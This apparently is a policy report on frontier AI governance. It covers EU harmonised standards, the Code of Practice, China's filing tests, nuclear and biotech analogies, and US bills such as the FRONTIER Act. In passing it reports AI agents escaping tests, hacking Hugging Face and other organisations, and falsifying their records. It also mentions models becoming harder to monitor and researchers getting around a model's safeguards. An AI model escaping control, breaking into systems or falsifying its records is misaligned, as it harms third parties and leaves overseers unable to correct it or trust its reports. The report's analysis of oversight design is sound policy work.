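EN 18286 ties the management system to the requirements of the Act, which is an improvement. But it still covers how a company works, and has much the same weakness as the chemical industry's Responsible Care codes. By December 2026, a buyer could not use the only AI standard with legal effect in the EU to find out whether a particular product was accurate or fair. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards includes reproducible tests and requirements on product design, but JTC 21 has yet to finish the standards where these matter most.

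### Who sits on JTC 21?

Some of the missing tests involve fundamental rights. Suppose hiring software shortlists 30 per cent of qualified men and 24 per cent of equally qualified women. The software passes if the standard allows one group's rate to be up to a fifth lower than another's. At the men's rate, 60 more of every 1,000 qualified women would be shortlisted. Deciding how large a gap to allow is a political choice.

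Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that industry dominates JTC 21, the committee making such choices. In its sample of 143 members, 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies and 9 per cent civil society. It complained to the Ombudsman and asked for the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes to be made public.

The Commission replied that writing technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The two counts may classify people differently, since an "independent" could be a consultant with corporate clients. Outsiders can't easily check, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.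 The Commission said it had no record of their other affiliations either.

Public-interest groups have some influence. An association of small businesses leads the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness, and ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, but this has to cover all their work on standards. A large technology company could easily afford to send more experts to JTC 21 than these groups can.

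Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude companies that make AI. That is a good reason not to copy the whole rule, but it does not justify letting a company's employees help write a standard without the public knowing who employs them.

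The Commission argues that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, so the court ruling that opened harmonised standards to the public does not cover them. Under this interpretation, people may eventually be able to read the limit on bias without ever learning who argued for it. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), but she cannot force it to comply.

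### The Code of Practice

The EU chose a faster route for general-purpose models. Their developers have had legal duties since August 2025, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI acting outside human control.

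Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of a Code of Practice that explains how to meet these duties. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, could comment on the drafts, and developers also had separate workshops with the experts. The experts finished the code in July 2025, less than a year after they began. They had a shorter text to write than JTC 21, and the chairs could overrule objections after hearing them, whereas a standards committee has to seek consensus.

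OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral were among the first to sign the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The Act applies to all these companies' models in the EU, whether or not the companies signed.

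A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it meets its legal duties, while one that refuses must convince officials that its own methods are adequate. But signing carries less legal weight than following a harmonised standard because, under the July 2026 regulation, codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity.

Under the Code, each developer of a model with systemic risk writes its own safety framework and explains how much risk it will accept. It sends the framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. It also agrees to report serious incidents, and to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. As in California, the developer does not need any agency to approve its framework before releasing a model.

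### The AI Office's first inquiries

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million, far more than California can seek for a violation of SB 53.

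The first test came from the summer's security incidents. At the end of July, soon after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic revealed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. Both companies had told the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient and asked both for more information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models' use.

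Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. This makes sense as policy, since an escaped agent can do as much damage as a released one, but it is harder to reconcile with the law's wording, because a company that loses control of a model has not obviously put it on the market. Signatories to the Code are expected to manage risks during development, but signing was voluntary.

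According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked the two companies further questions in November, including how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three think tanks, along with researchers and politicians, warn that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. So far the AI Office has mostly asked developers for answers, and it would need its own technical staff to check them.

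### Tests and filing in China

In China, a company needs the regulator's acceptance before it launches most public chatbots. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued rules on generative AI. The rules require a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company tests its model and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, which tries out the model and passes the application to the national office.

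Despite the name, "filing" works much like a licence, because the company has to wait for the regulator to accept the filing. The regulator had accepted 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. Companies that build an app on an already accepted model can use a simpler registration.

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes the tests. The government's standards agency supervises it, and the internet regulator guides its work. Chinese law distinguishes mandatory standards, which everyone must follow and anyone can read for free, from recommended ones. One mandatory standard, in force since September 2025, specifies how companies must label AI-generated content.

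TC260's security requirements for generative AI became a recommended national standard in November 2025. Companies have little choice but to follow them, because officials use them to judge filings. The 2024 version listed 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Companies had to put at least 1,000 test questions to a model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, and could refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones.

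These pass marks set an exact target for companies, which the EU's standards do not yet do. But a pass rate is better suited to frequent, minor failures than to rare disasters. A model that gave 100 bad answers out of 1,000 would pass, whether those answers were mildly offensive or explained how to attack a power station. In September 2025, TC260 published a framework that covers weapons and loss of control over AI, but it is only guidance.

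Companies such as Alibaba and Huawei take part in TC260's working groups, and the committee let Microsoft and several other foreign firms join in 2016. Industry can also influence the regulator's own rules. A draft of the 2023 rules required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no chatbot could guarantee. After companies and academics commented, the final version called for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempted AI that companies develop but don't offer to the public in China. Agents that escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's did, would therefore fall outside the filing system, although other Chinese laws forbid hacking.

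### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

For high-risk systems in the EU, elected legislators decided which uses need protection and left others to define "appropriate" accuracy. JTC 21 can set a limit or let each company choose one. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law, but says it has no power to interfere in the technical content of one that complies. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object after the Commission cites a standard, but may find it hard to tell which decisions about rights are hidden in the technical details, especially without the committee's minutes.

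For the most capable models, the developer chooses the level of risk and the AI Office can challenge that choice. The EU therefore gives companies more freedom over models that might help someone make a biological weapon than over software that ranks job applicants. A practical reason is that nobody yet knows how to write a reliable test for many of the dangers of frontier models.

In China the state makes the decision. The companies and experts on TC260 help turn the government's priorities into tests, but the regulator can reject a model whatever its score. It doesn't have to explain a refusal in public, and citizens can't vote out the people who set the limits. Those limits protect the government from criticism as well as the public from harm.

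Neither the EU's Code nor China's tests set a maximum probability of catastrophe. Under the Code, a developer must at least write down how it decides what risk is acceptable and be ready to defend its reasoning to the AI Office.

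## How far do the nuclear and biological cases apply to AI?

People who propose rules for AI often borrow them from nuclear power or biology. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as Klyman and Piliero recount in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024). Signatories of a 2023 open letter asked AI companies for a pause much like the one biologists observed in 1974. A borrowed rule is likely to work only if AI shares the features of nuclear power or biology that made the rule work there.

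### Six cases from twenty

Loke looked for past cases that resembled AI during a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Internet searches, reading and colleagues produced 20 leads. Loke spent an hour or two on each and scored it 5, 3 or 1 on how far private actors led the effort (*P*), how far it concerned a technology (*T*) and how far it dealt with harm to third parties (*H*). The total was a weighted average:

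S = (2P + 2T + H) / 5

A wholly private effort that hardly concerned outsiders (5, 5 and 1) would score 4.2, the same as an effort to prevent serious harm with some government involvement (3, 5 and 5), although the second seems closer to the AI case. Loke used intuition as well as the scores to shortlist seven cases, then dropped one for lack of information. Besides the physicists of 1939–40 and Asilomar, Loke discusses efforts by biology journals, synthetic biologists, DNA manufacturers and nanotechnology companies.

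Loke wanted to score how far the participants' interests conflicted and how uncertain the risk was, but could not gather enough information in the time available. These omissions matter for AI because AI companies compete fiercely and disagree about the danger.

Loke calls the ratings highly subjective and is wary of inferring causes from them. Loke asks what makes self-governance more likely to occur, but somebody tried it in all six cases. The study can therefore compare successes with failures, but it cannot show why people in other fields never tried.

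### Loke's five factors in late 2026

The successful efforts followed events that made the danger seem real, such as the outbreak of war. Efforts to govern nanotechnology had no such event behind them, and they failed. AI has now had one, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents. Six companies signed the White House Accord within three months of the attack. Loke had advised people worried about AI to decide in advance which incidents would serve as alarms and to be ready to use them. But the attack killed nobody, so it may not hold the public's attention for as long as Three Mile Island did.

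The threat of regulation is weaker from the US federal government than elsewhere. President Trump has told AI companies to police themselves, while California and the EU can both fine them. Loke found no threat of regulation in the physicists' case, so such a threat may not be essential.

How small the AI field is depends on which companies one counts. Only six companies signed the Accord, fewer than the laboratories Szilard had to persuade. But Klyman and Piliero report that firms around the world built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, and no major Chinese developer was among the first to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Loke suggests that only the groups trying to build the most powerful AI may need to agree. That is reasonable for the newest dangers, but agreement among those groups will no longer be enough once other companies catch up.

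Scientific journals controlled what the physicists published and helped the biologists organise their moratorium. Journals have little power over AI companies, which can sell a model without publishing a paper. A large business partner such as Amazon, one of Anthropic's main cloud providers, might have more power. But after Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department, not Amazon, took the model off the market.

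Many respected AI scientists want restraint, including the senior employees who asked in July for help in slowing automated AI development. They have less control than Fermi or Berg, who could hold back their own work. If an AI researcher stops working on a model, a colleague can take over. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that companies and many of the signatories promptly ignored the 2023 call for a pause.

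Loke also observes that governments usually turn private rules into official ones. California did so with developers' safety frameworks in SB 53. But this can take many years. NIH issued its guidelines 16 months after Asilomar, whereas DNA companies agreed on screening in 2009 and federal grant holders had no rule about which suppliers to use until 2026.

### When customers impose a standard

Loke takes the definition of self-governance from two economists who have studied it in commercial markets. One of them, Stephen Maurer, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* that self-governance seems to work only when suppliers have big customers, high fixed costs and thin profit margins. He credits private initiatives of this kind with a 97 per cent fall in dolphin deaths worldwide.

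Customers can enforce a safety standard without all insisting on it, if the remaining orders are too few to sustain a supplier that ignores it. Suppose a supplier has fixed costs of $10 million a year and makes $10 on each order, so it needs a million orders a year to break even. Customers place five million orders a year. If those responsible for 85 per cent of the orders insist on the standard, only 750,000 orders remain for a supplier that ignores it, and it loses money. If it made $20 on each order, it would need only 500,000 and could survive.

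Frontier developers have high fixed costs, but their customers include hundreds of millions of individuals, who cannot easily act together. The chip maker Nvidia might instead impose a standard as a supplier, by refusing to sell to careless developers, but it would lose sales.

*Industry Self-Governance and National Security* (Engelhardt and Maurer, 2012) models an industry whose products could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. After a disaster, suppliers may have to pay damages and may also face excessive regulation. In the model, the fear of excessive regulation is never an adequate substitute for full liability, and even makes matters worse. When large customers have strong market power, however, the rules they enforce come close to the best possible ones. Established suppliers could also use a high standard to keep out new competitors, and the FTC's chairman suspects AI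 companies of wanting to do this.

This theoretical result depends on the model's assumptions, but it is a reason not to rely on AI companies' fear of a public backlash. American nuclear utilities feared one too, but they also had to share the cost of one another's accidents.

### Four technologies compared

Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, compared the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. His ratings are in the first four columns of this table, and the last column applies the same criteria to frontier AI.

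| | Nuclear | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling over time | No | No | Yes for new models, no for copies |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Chips, but not the finished model |

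Genetic engineering is rated "no" for military uses based on policy at the time of Asilomar, though that rating was wrong for the Soviet Union even then. The internet is rated "no" for risks based on what its designers foresaw.

Encryption is the least familiar of the four cases and perhaps the most useful. From the late 1970s the American government treated strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Determined users abroad got them anyway, and some evidence suggests that American software companies lost sales. Engineers also built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and security researchers were still finding flaws connected with them in 2023. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models also relied on export law, but it lasted less than three weeks, which was too short to cause the same kind of damage.

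Vermeer concludes that the right form of governance depends on how AI develops. Something like nuclear governance would suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment. AI that is dangerous but cheap to build would need something closer to the biologists' approach, in which trusted public bodies help researchers agree on rules. The same AI model may start out expensive to build and become cheap. If a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, training it will cost about $12 million in four years. Rules written for expensive AI may then have to work for cheap AI.

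### Uranium, DNA and chips

Controls on nuclear material have worked better than many people expected. President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, according to Vermeer, and one of those, South Africa, later gave them up. Secrecy was less reliable, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Control efforts therefore focused mainly on things that inspectors could find and count, such as fissionable material and missiles.

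Training a frontier model also requires physical equipment. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for AI. A government can count advanced chips and restrict their sale, much as it can with uranium.

A finished AI model is much harder to contain. If its weights fill a terabyte, anyone with access can copy them in about 13 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. Once a company releases the weights, no government can recall the copies, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards with further training.

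Selling access to a model over the internet resembles selling synthetic DNA, because the company sees each request, can find out who is asking, and can refuse. A model that people download and run themselves is closer to a benchtop DNA synthesiser without a lock. Rules for screening DNA orders can therefore be applied to models sold this way over the internet, but they would do nothing about downloaded ones.

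Klyman and Piliero also argue that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military use, whereas an AI model that helps chemists find drugs might also help a terrorist make nerve gas. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, disputes that the nuclear line is hard. She points out that most nuclear proliferation crises were about where it lay, and that governments had to negotiate it. She is right about the history, but the negotiators could measure uranium enrichment, and nobody has found a comparable measure for AI models. Fuel for an ordinary power reactor is usually less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons material is typically about 90 per cent.

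### Ownership, speed and rivalry

The US government owned nearly all the country's nuclear plants in 1946 because it had paid for them. Private companies own the frontier AI models and employ most of the people who understand them, so a government that seized a data centre would still need the companies' staff.

AI also changes faster than the technologies for which committees usually write rules. The EU's first harmonised AI standard took more than three years. Between February and September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 and Astra. Waiting for the technology to settle down is also risky. Vermeer describes a dilemma named after the writer David Collingridge: the effects of a new technology are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change, and by the time they are obvious it has become hard to change.

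New evidence about the danger let NIH relax its rules on recombinant DNA. AI developers can measure how often a model completes a hacking task, but they cannot infer from this how likely a catastrophe is. Better measurements also may not lead to better rules. Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before* describes a federal study of nearly 200 facial recognition programs, which found that false matches were more than 100 times as common for some groups as for others. Thousands of American police forces can still buy such software without meeting any standard.

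Rivalry between countries affected the nuclear and biological cases differently. War made American physicists more willing to keep secrets from Germany. At Asilomar, the five Soviet delegates joined the consensus on safety while their government was secretly working on biological weapons. Scientists from rival countries can sincerely agree without binding their governments. AI also involves commercial rivalry, and American competition law restricts the agreements that might reduce it.

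### The trouble with famous cases

People mostly compare AI with cases they have already heard of. Vermeer chose his four cases mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy them. Aidinoff and Kaiser warn against relying only on the Manhattan Project or Asilomar.

Looking mainly at famous successes can make an irrelevant factor seem important. Suppose 80 risky technologies began in small fields and 20 in large ones, and scientists agreed on limits for one-tenth of each group. Eight of the ten successes would come from small fields. A historian who studied only those ten might conclude that small fields are better at restraint, even though large fields had the same success rate.

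A later episode in the same science makes Asilomar look less typical. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies from gene-edited embryos. He had broken Chinese rules and ignored scientists' public warnings, and other researchers had known about the work without stopping it. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years. When leading scientists then called for a worldwide moratorium on such births, others equally prominent opposed it. Vermeer attributes the difference from Asilomar partly to the size of the field and partly to the subject, since people found it easier to agree about laboratory safety than about the ethics of altering human embryos. Proposals to slow AI raise questions of both safety and ethics.

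Aidinoff and Kaiser add the lesser-known example of the lie detector. In the 1920s an American court refused to accept its results as evidence, and judges have mostly kept it out of criminal trials since. But those decisions applied only in court, and employers used the test anyway. By 1983 they and others outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year just to decide whom to employ.

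Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude from three historical cases that self-policing by experts is never enough. Three cases are limited evidence for such a general claim, but INPO's reliance on an insurer and a regulator supports it.

### Which lessons carry over?

A lesson that depends on how people respond to money is more likely to apply to AI than one that depends on the properties of uranium. The auditors in Gujarat measured smoke and waste water, but an AI company's auditor under the Accord will have the same financial reason to be lenient.

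| Lesson | What it depends on | Does frontier AI share this? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors are lenient when clients choose and pay them | Clients can replace a strict auditor | Yes |
| Competitors can police one another | One firm's accident hurts the rest, and someone can penalise the careless | The first part, probably; the second, only weakly |
| Controlling a material limits who can build | The material is scarce, necessary and easy to count | Yes for training, as long as it takes many advanced chips |
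| Sellers can screen their customers | Users must go through a seller | Only for hosted models |
| Funders can impose safety rules | Researchers need public money | Hardly, because private investors and customers pay |
| Reviewers can stop dangerous papers | A few journals control publication | No |
| A short pause gives time to assess the danger | A few people can stop the work, and tests can settle the main questions | A few companies could stop, but the tests do not yet exist |

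## Which divisions of roles have been proposed for AI, and how does each fare?

Most proposals for governing frontier AI follow one of five designs: a licensing agency, licensed private regulators, an industry body like INPO, mandatory audits, or liability with compulsory insurance. The table shows who would perform each function in a typical version of each design. The bills in Congress mix them, and none had become law by early December 2026.

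| Function | Licensing agency | Private regulators | Industry body | Mandatory audits | Liability and insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting acceptable risk | Agency, under a statute | Legislature, as outcomes | Members | Developer, above a public minimum | Courts, through damages |
| Writing technical rules | Agency | Private regulators | Industry body | Developer | Insurers, as policy conditions |
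| Checking compliance | Agency or its testers | Private regulators | Peer inspectors | Outside auditors | Insurers' inspectors |
| Punishing breaches | Agency | State, on a private regulator's report | Other members | State | Courts and insurers |
| Sharing incident information | Developers to agency | Developers to private regulator and state | Members to one another | Developers to state | Claimants and developers to insurers |
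| Paying for harm | Developer, through the courts | The same | The same | The same | Compulsory insurance |

### A licensing agency

Sam Altman's comparison with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission pointed towards licensing, and Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, has now proposed it in his MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

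Under a licensing system, a developer must show that its model is safe before selling it. Without licensing, officials must discover a danger, gather evidence and decide to act while the company is preparing to sell the model or already selling it.

However, officials may not know enough to judge the proof. The FAA certified the 737 MAX without fully understanding its new software, and AI models change much faster than aircraft. A small agency could also become a bottleneck. If its staff can review two models a month and developers submit three, twelve models will be waiting after a year.

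Schiff's bill would bring in expertise through independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess models and developers. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. The evaluators would test models against federal standards before internal use as well as before release. OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so a licence required only for sale would not have covered it. But most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, and the government would have to compete with AI companies to hire evaluators.

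Both bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it. A separate agency would avoid this conflict but would probably take longer to set up.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a market in regulation. A legislature would set the outcomes that companies must achieve, and licensed private regulators would compete to design rules that achieve them. Each company would have to hire one. For self-driving cars, the legislature might set a maximum number of deaths per million miles. Private regulators could pay enough to attract engineers, and competition would reward those that found cheaper ways to meet the target.

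The closest bill to this in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license verification organisations. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed organisation.

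Each organisation would propose its own tests when it applied for a licence. It could demand access to a developer's records, systems and staff. At least every six months, it would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It could recommend corrections, but the July text does not clearly require the developer to make them.

The bill sets one broad outcome: a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Roughly, a model passes if

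B > pL

Here *B* is the expected benefit, *p* is the chance of a catastrophe and *L* is the loss it would cause. A model with an expected benefit of $100 billion could pass despite a 5 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $50 billion. Much of the benefit would go to the company and its customers, while strangers could bear most of the loss. To protect those strangers, a legislature could instead set a maximum probability of disaster.

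Verification organisations also have the auditor's usual reason to be lenient. Suppose one has *n* clients that each pay the same fee. A lenient report keeps one client, but exposure costs the organisation its licence and therefore all *n*. If the chance of exposure is *q*, an organisation that cares only about money will be lenient when

q < 1/n

The bill would cover few developers. If six of them divide their business evenly among three private regulators, each regulator has two clients, and the chance of exposure must be at least one-half to keep a regulator honest. With two regulators and three clients each, a chance of one-third is enough. More competition between private regulators can therefore make them less strict.

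The July text of the bill is meant to make faulty verification more likely to be exposed. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments to check a licensed organisation's findings, and would have to revoke its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too risky, unless the organisation had found the problem and recommended an adequate correction. But the bill would protect licensed organisations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, because victims would have to prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

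The Under Secretary could instead choose which organisation assesses which developer, as Gujarat did with its auditors. Developers could then no longer pick lenient regulators, but this would also remove the main attraction of Hadfield and Clark's market, which is that developers can reward cheaper and better regulators.

### An industry body like INPO

Simpson and colleagues mainly argue that voluntary initiatives can use companies' own expertise and resources to reduce risks. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and make five recommendations to industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum and two to regulators.

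An AI body closely modelled on INPO would borrow engineers from several companies, send them to a rival's offices for weeks, and grade the rival's security and monitoring. The OpenAI managers who missed the significance of the agents' message board might have benefited from a visitor who had seen similar behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's models, for example, had also broken into outside systems during tests.

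AI companies could probably afford an inspection body like INPO. Suppose, with invented figures, that a serious failure at one company would cost each of five others $2 billion in lost business and new restrictions. If inspections cut the yearly chance of that failure from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the five would together save an expected $100 million a year, which is about INPO's entire budget in 2010.

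But AI companies can also gain from a rival's trouble. When Anthropic had to switch off its Fable 5 model in June, customers could turn to other companies' models, whereas most electricity customers in 1979 could not change supplier. Competitors have little reason to pay for inspections unless a failure frightens the public or brings new restrictions on everyone.

An AI body would also lack the insurer and regulator that back INPO, and a member could leave without penalty. Congress could change that by requiring firms to be in good standing with the body before they release a frontier model. The body would then have more power over new competitors, so outsiders would need seats on the panel that decides which firms are in good standing.

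### Mandatory audits under public oversight

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants the law to require audits of every frontier developer. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, says that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behavior is getting harder to understand (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). In September OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's proposal for independent audits, the first time it had backed such a federal mandate (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

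Under the July text, a company would need an annual audit once it had revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own safety framework. No agency would have to approve each model or write detailed technical rules, so audits could start sooner than licensing. Audits would also make it harder for a company to break its written promises unnoticed.

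A company that promised very little could still pass. To address this, the July text would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for every framework and the verification organisations judge whether the largest developers' frameworks were adequate. A developer below the "very large" threshold would be subject only to the minimum requirements and the annual audit.

The July text bars a company from making an auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. But the company would still choose the auditor and could hire a different one the following year. Gujarat's original audit scheme had the same weakness.

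Officials might not see the whole audit report either. Under one clause of the July text, the Under Secretary receives a redacted copy, but another clause requires an unredacted copy of anything the developer publishes with redactions. One supporter of the bill, quoted by Capitol Releases, asked its sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions.

### Liability with compulsory insurance

The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. Hugging Face could have used such a rule against OpenAI. Two other bills, Trahan's CLAIM Act and one by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains.

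A developer worth less than the harm it might cause still has too little reason to prevent that harm. Suppose a company worth $5 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. Its expected loss is at most $5 million a year, so a safeguard that halves the risk saves it at most $2.5 million a year. If the law makes it insure against the full $50 billion, a fair premium is $50 million a year, and the same safeguard saves $25 million. The company would then have reason to buy the safeguard even if it cost $10 million a year.

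The government would not need to know how to make a model safe, because the company and its insurer would have reason to find out. Something like this happens in nuclear power. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who found that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they manage risk, not just by whether they meet the legal minimum.

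An insurer would struggle to price the policy, though. If one expert puts the yearly chance of that disaster at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, the fair annual premium is anywhere from $500 million to $500,000. Insurers might also refuse to cover $50 billion at all. The Price-Anderson Act addressed this by capping liability and sharing it.

Kierans and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which a federal body would certify developers' risk management. They argue that a cap on liability could encourage companies to adopt strict standards voluntarily. But a developer that will never pay for harm above the cap has less reason to prevent that harm, so the certification requirements would have to be strict enough to compensate.

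Victims would still have to prove what happened. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators who fail to provide adequate security remain liable for harm done by others, and think AI companies should likewise be liable for misuse of their models. That would help a victim whose attacker used a stolen model, but it would help less if the developer's records were wrong. OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their records. The European Union proposed a separate AI liability law but abandoned it in early 2025.

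### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act began in June as part of a wider draft called the Great American AI Act. LawAI says Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to override state AI laws. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. The sponsors then spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed its effect on state laws, according to Capitol Releases.

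The bill would also cut the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Unlike California's law, it would count a loss of control as a serious incident even if nobody died or was injured. The 72 hours would start when a developer has enough information to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In late May a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission, so the company might have had to report this more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and OpenAI could have argued that the agents' early activity was too minor to report.

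Supporters of the bill wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal rules were ready. The July text would have immediately stopped states from enforcing certain new duties on developers, but it would have given large developers a year to publish their federal frameworks. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI had suggested in June that Congress copy the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states. This would avoid a gap if the federal duties began the day the state laws were overridden.

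Anthropic's own draft became public through a Politico report in October. CNA says the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

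Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule, because the Commerce Department forced it to suspend two models in June without explaining the danger. Its complaint about that order was still fair, and the July FRONTIER text also addresses it. Under that text, officials would have to describe the danger and say what would end the order. They could no longer use export controls or any other existing law to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

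On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that is closer to licensing. According to MeriTalk, NIST would write safety standards, and independent auditors would verify that developers met federal safeguards before releasing the riskiest models. Government and independent experts would test models continuously. Cantwell also wants a direct line to China for serious AI incidents.

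A September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes furthest. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission, and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents have already entered secured systems, so the scope of the ban depends greatly on whether a model must meet one criterion or several.

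Democrats won both chambers in November, and the proposals became stricter. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, so far without Obernolte as a sponsor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only weaker state laws and require more incident reports. It would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The SAFE draft and Schiff's bill followed within weeks.

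| Proposal | Who checks | Who can stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Auditors and licensed verification organisations | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent | Overrides them on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Verification organisations | Commerce Department | Overrides only weaker ones |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Overrides some |
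| MONITOR Act | Verification organisations | Commerce Department, by refusing approval | Leaves stronger ones in force |
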